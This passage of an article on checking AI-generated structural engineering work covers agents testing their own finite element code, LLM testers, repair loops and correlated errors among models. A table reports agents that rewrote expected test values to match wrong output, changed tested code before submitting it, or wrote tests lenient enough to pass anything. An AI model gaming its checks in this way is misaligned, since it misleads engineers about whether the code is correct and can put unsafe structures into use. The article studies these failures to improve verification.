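The checks that pass test properties shared by all beams, or at least all beams with this load, while those that fail depend on this beam's ends being free to rotate. She could also have found the mistake by reading the supports in the input file, not just the numbers. The error does no harm for the IPE 300, which is stiff enough either way. But if the agent used the same model to find the lightest beam that meets the deflection limit, it could choose an IPE 180, which would actually sag 61 mm.

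Automatic checks of the inputs can have the same gap. Before solving a model, the VFEAgent system of Zhang and colleagues checks that the data have the right format, the supports prevent the structure from moving freely, the material values are plausible, and every dimension on the drawing appears in the model. A beam with both ends fixed by mistake would pass all four checks.

### What goes wrong when agents test their own code

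AI agents make much the same mistake when they check finite element programs they have written. Hamdi and colleagues at Boston University gave 15 models 17 programming tasks, such as simulating the bending of a thin plate, the stress in yielding metal and the vibration of a block. Each model attempted every task five times without running its code. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most programs right (87.1%) and DeepSeek V4 Flash the fewest (32.9%).

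The models also wrote tests, which had to accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra led with 82.6%, while Claude Fable 5.1, which had been the best at programming, scored only 49.9%.

Six of the models then worked as agents that could run and revise their code. In a minimal setup called SimpleAgent, this raised Claude Opus 5's Pass@3 score from 90.6% to the 96.5% mentioned earlier. It also raised the model's Pass^3 score, which requires all three attempts to succeed, from 65.9% to 77.1%. None of the six models scored above 78.8% on Pass^3 in either of two agent setups.

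The agents submitted 249 wrong programs that they had checked and passed or had otherwise accepted. The researchers sorted the failures into six categories, and one program could fall into several.

| Failed self-check | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few situations tested | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube; it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Only general properties tested | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a program because its stiffness matrix was symmetric and it handled rigid movement correctly |
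| Test and program share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both |
| Test changed to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Program changed after the test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a tested formula and submitted it unchecked |
| Test too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so a result of zero would have passed |

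As with the sum of the reactions in the beam example, a program that fails the symmetry or rigid-movement check is wrong, but many wrong programs pass. The percentages describe only failed programs. Agents that succeeded may have tested just as poorly but made no mistake.

### A language model as the tester

Hamdi and colleagues then separated programming from testing, with GPT-6 Astra writing the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 testing them. The tester worked from the task description and could run the program but not read its source code, so it could not copy the programmer's reasoning. It kept its tests from one version of the program to the next, and only it could submit the final program. This pair scored 97.6% on Pass@3 and 88.8% on Pass^3, the best results in the study. With the roles reversed, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%.

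One run with the roles reversed shows how a separate tester can help. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for rubber-like materials that matched an exact solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra, the tester, tried other loads and meshes and found errors. It also moved every point on the block's boundary sideways by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with the boundary, but one did not, which led Claude Fable 5.1 to find a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 tests and the independent evaluation.

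These results contradict a view common two years ago. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that LLMs cannot verify answers, whether their own or another model's. Part of their evidence came from a puzzle in which the solver colours the points of a network so that connected points have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at finding them, and letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse because it sometimes rejected correct ones. They proposed that LLMs should generate candidate answers and help to build checkers, while sound external programs, meaning ones that never accept a wrong answer, decide which answers to accept.

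The 2024 claim is out of date as a general statement about LLMs, but a weaker version still has support. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to give better answers did not make it equally better at checking them, although researchers could train checking directly. The different rankings in the Boston study also support the weaker version.

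The Boston tester also wrote tests for a computer to run, rather than only giving an opinion. The program's output counts as independent evidence under the definition in *Grading the Graders*, but the expected values still came from an LLM. The arrangement is therefore fairly close to what Kambhampati and colleagues recommended, except that the tester was not sound, since six of the 85 programs it approved were wrong.

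All six failures involved the Specht triangle, a finite element for thin plates. The 15 models had produced its formulas correctly in only 4 of 75 single attempts. Yet both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 100% when the researchers asked them to write specified tests for this element. Writing a test to a description is evidently easier than devising one that will expose an unknown error. Engineers can expect an LLM to be weakest at testing code on subjects where the code is also hard to write.

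The gain from the separate tester is also uncertain. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and they did not run either model alone as an agent. The two models scored 68.8% and 79.4% on Pass^3 in single attempts, so part of the rise to 88.8% may come from running the code rather than from the separate tester. The study makes a good case for adding an LLM tester to an engineer's checks, but it does not justify dropping the hand calculation.

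### When the checker guides the repair

An LLM can also use a checker's findings to improve a design. Luo and colleagues at Fuzhou University tested this on beams, trusses and frames in an August 2026 study. Their system, described earlier as adding clauses from the Chinese codes to its reports, has three layers of checks.

The first layer tests the finite element program on ten standard cases. Its results must match textbook formulas to within 1%, or separate models in the commercial program ANSYS to within 2–3%. One case is a simply supported beam with a moment of 45 kNm, the same as in the IPE 300. The next layer checks each new model before the program solves it. The model must contain nodes, at least one support and correctly applied loads, and the user is asked to confirm a sketch of it. The last layer compares the results with limits, including those on deflection, stress and the slenderness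 of compressed truss members.

If a design breaks a limit, the system gives the LLM that limit and the size of the violation. The LLM changes the sizes or materials and the program analyses the design again, for up to ten rounds. The system then runs another loop to improve designs that comply but score poorly on safety, economy and other measures.

The team ran 44 cases ten times each. With a single prompt, one agent with tools, or five agents without feedback, 56.8% of the designs complied with the limits. With feedback, 98.6% did, so the improvement came from the feedback and not from the number of agents. The six runs that still failed were all frames, where changing the sizes of the members could not correct a poor layout. The system marked these designs as failed and left the decision to the engineer, as such a tool should.

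The 98.6% is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The loop continues until the checker finds no violation, and the score then counts the designs that pass the same checker. The score shows that the LLM can follow the checker's feedback, but not that the checker tests everything that matters. The experiments also replaced the user with automatic default answers, so they did not measure how often a person would notice a wrong support in the sketch.

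The designs' average minimum safety factor also fell, from about 10.4 to 6.7, while material use fell by 5.8%. The Fuzhou team reasonably describes this as removing excess, and 6.7 is still a large factor, but the excess had also protected the structures against problems that the checker did not cover.

Suppose a checker tests only stress and deflection, using the framework's deflection limit of 1/250 of the span for simply supported beams. For the 6 m beam, a repair loop that saves steel could settle on an IPE 240, which has acceptable stress and sags 20.6 mm against a limit of 24 mm. But if no floor holds its top edge, this beam buckles sideways at a moment of about 51 kNm, and the design moment is over 60 kNm with the usual safety factors on the loads. The heavier IPE 300 might have been strong enough even without a buckling check, but the loop would choose the lighter beam because it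 passes both tests.

An office can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of the repair loop. It might give the LLM the deflection and stress results during the repair, then have a separate program or an engineer run the complete code check once at the end. If many repaired designs fail that check, the loop is producing designs that pass the first checks only because those checks are incomplete. Feeding the final check back into the loop would raise the compliance figure, but the office would then have no independent way to measure compliance. The Fuzhou team has left a blind comparison by registered engineers to future work.

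### Why agreement is weak evidence

Engineers often trust an answer more when several runs or models agree on it. Comparing answers helps catch random slips, but every run can contain the same misunderstanding. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. GPT-4.1 answered each science question 50 times. At least 80% of its answers agreed on 77% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. Newer models answer such questions much better, so the 48% figure does not apply to them. However, a smaller check on three Claude models found the same overconfidence, and some of the confident errors appeared in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

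For two checkers, the risk depends on how often each accepts a wrong answer and on how strongly their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that both accept the same wrong answer as

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts wrong answers and ρ is the correlation of their errors. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and the other 5%.

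| Correlation of errors | Wrong answers that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% |

At the highest correlation, the weaker checker adds nothing, because it accepts every wrong answer that the better one accepts. The two middle values come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues read 15 open-weight models' judgments from their internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Yet pairing models from different families only reduced the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the judgments, such pairing raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%.

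The Institution of Structural Engineers' rule that a checker should not use the same LLM as the designer is still sensible, but an office that can choose its checking model should care more about how many errors the model catches than about which company made it. Even an accurate model from another company may repeat the errors of the designer's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

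Adding more models helps less and less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the errors of nine LLM judges on about 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that k such judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. Even an unlimited panel with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

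Disagreement between two checkers is more useful than agreement, because two programs that both check for the wrong requirement will agree. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that disagreements between two separately built, verified checkers revealed errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The checkers' proofs relied on different tools, which limited shared errors in the proofs, but nothing similar limited shared errors in the specifications.

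Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. The user asks about a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" has made a mistake. An engineer could ask in one conversation whether a beam stays within its deflection limit and in another whether it exceeds that limit. This catches only contradictions, so a model that wrongly assumes fixed ends in both conversations will pass.

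The surest way to make a check independent is to take the expected result from a source other than the agent. The 9.6 mm comes from a formula in a book, and the supports come from the drawing. If the engineer asks the agent for the formula and the support conditions, her hand calculation may repeat the agent's mistake.

### When there is no cheap check

Some results, such as how a car body crumples or how many years a welded joint will last under waves, cannot be checked quickly on paper. The engineer may still be able to ask the tool for something easier to check. One example uses the lower bound theorem of plasticity, which applies to structures that are ductile and do not buckle. If a set of internal forces balances the loads without exceeding the strength anywhere, the structure can carry those loads. An LLM could propose such forces for a complicated steel connection, and the engineer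 would only have to check the balance and the strength at each point, regardless of how the LLM found the forces. Applying the theorem also reveals the mistake in the beam model, because fixed ends need a moment of 30 kNm at each support and simple supports cannot provide it. The theorem does not cover deflection, which needs a separate check.

A calculation can also have parts that are easy to check even if the whole is not. For the welded joint, the engineer can check the stress under a single wave by hand and look up the fatigue curve in the design standard. A specialist can then concentrate on the remaining parts, which are the wave history and the way the damage adds up.

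If the uncertain part still controls the design, the office needs new evidence. A second engineer can build a model from the drawings without seeing the first model. A laboratory can test a specimen, or the builder can load the finished structure and measure its deflection before anyone uses it. These checks are expensive, and the office should include them in the cost of using the AI tool. Ordinary safety factors allow for variation in loads and materials, not for a model that is wrong by a factor of five, so adding a larger one does not replace these checks. If the office cannot afford the evidence, it can still use the AI result to generate ideas, but it should base the design on a method it knows how to check.
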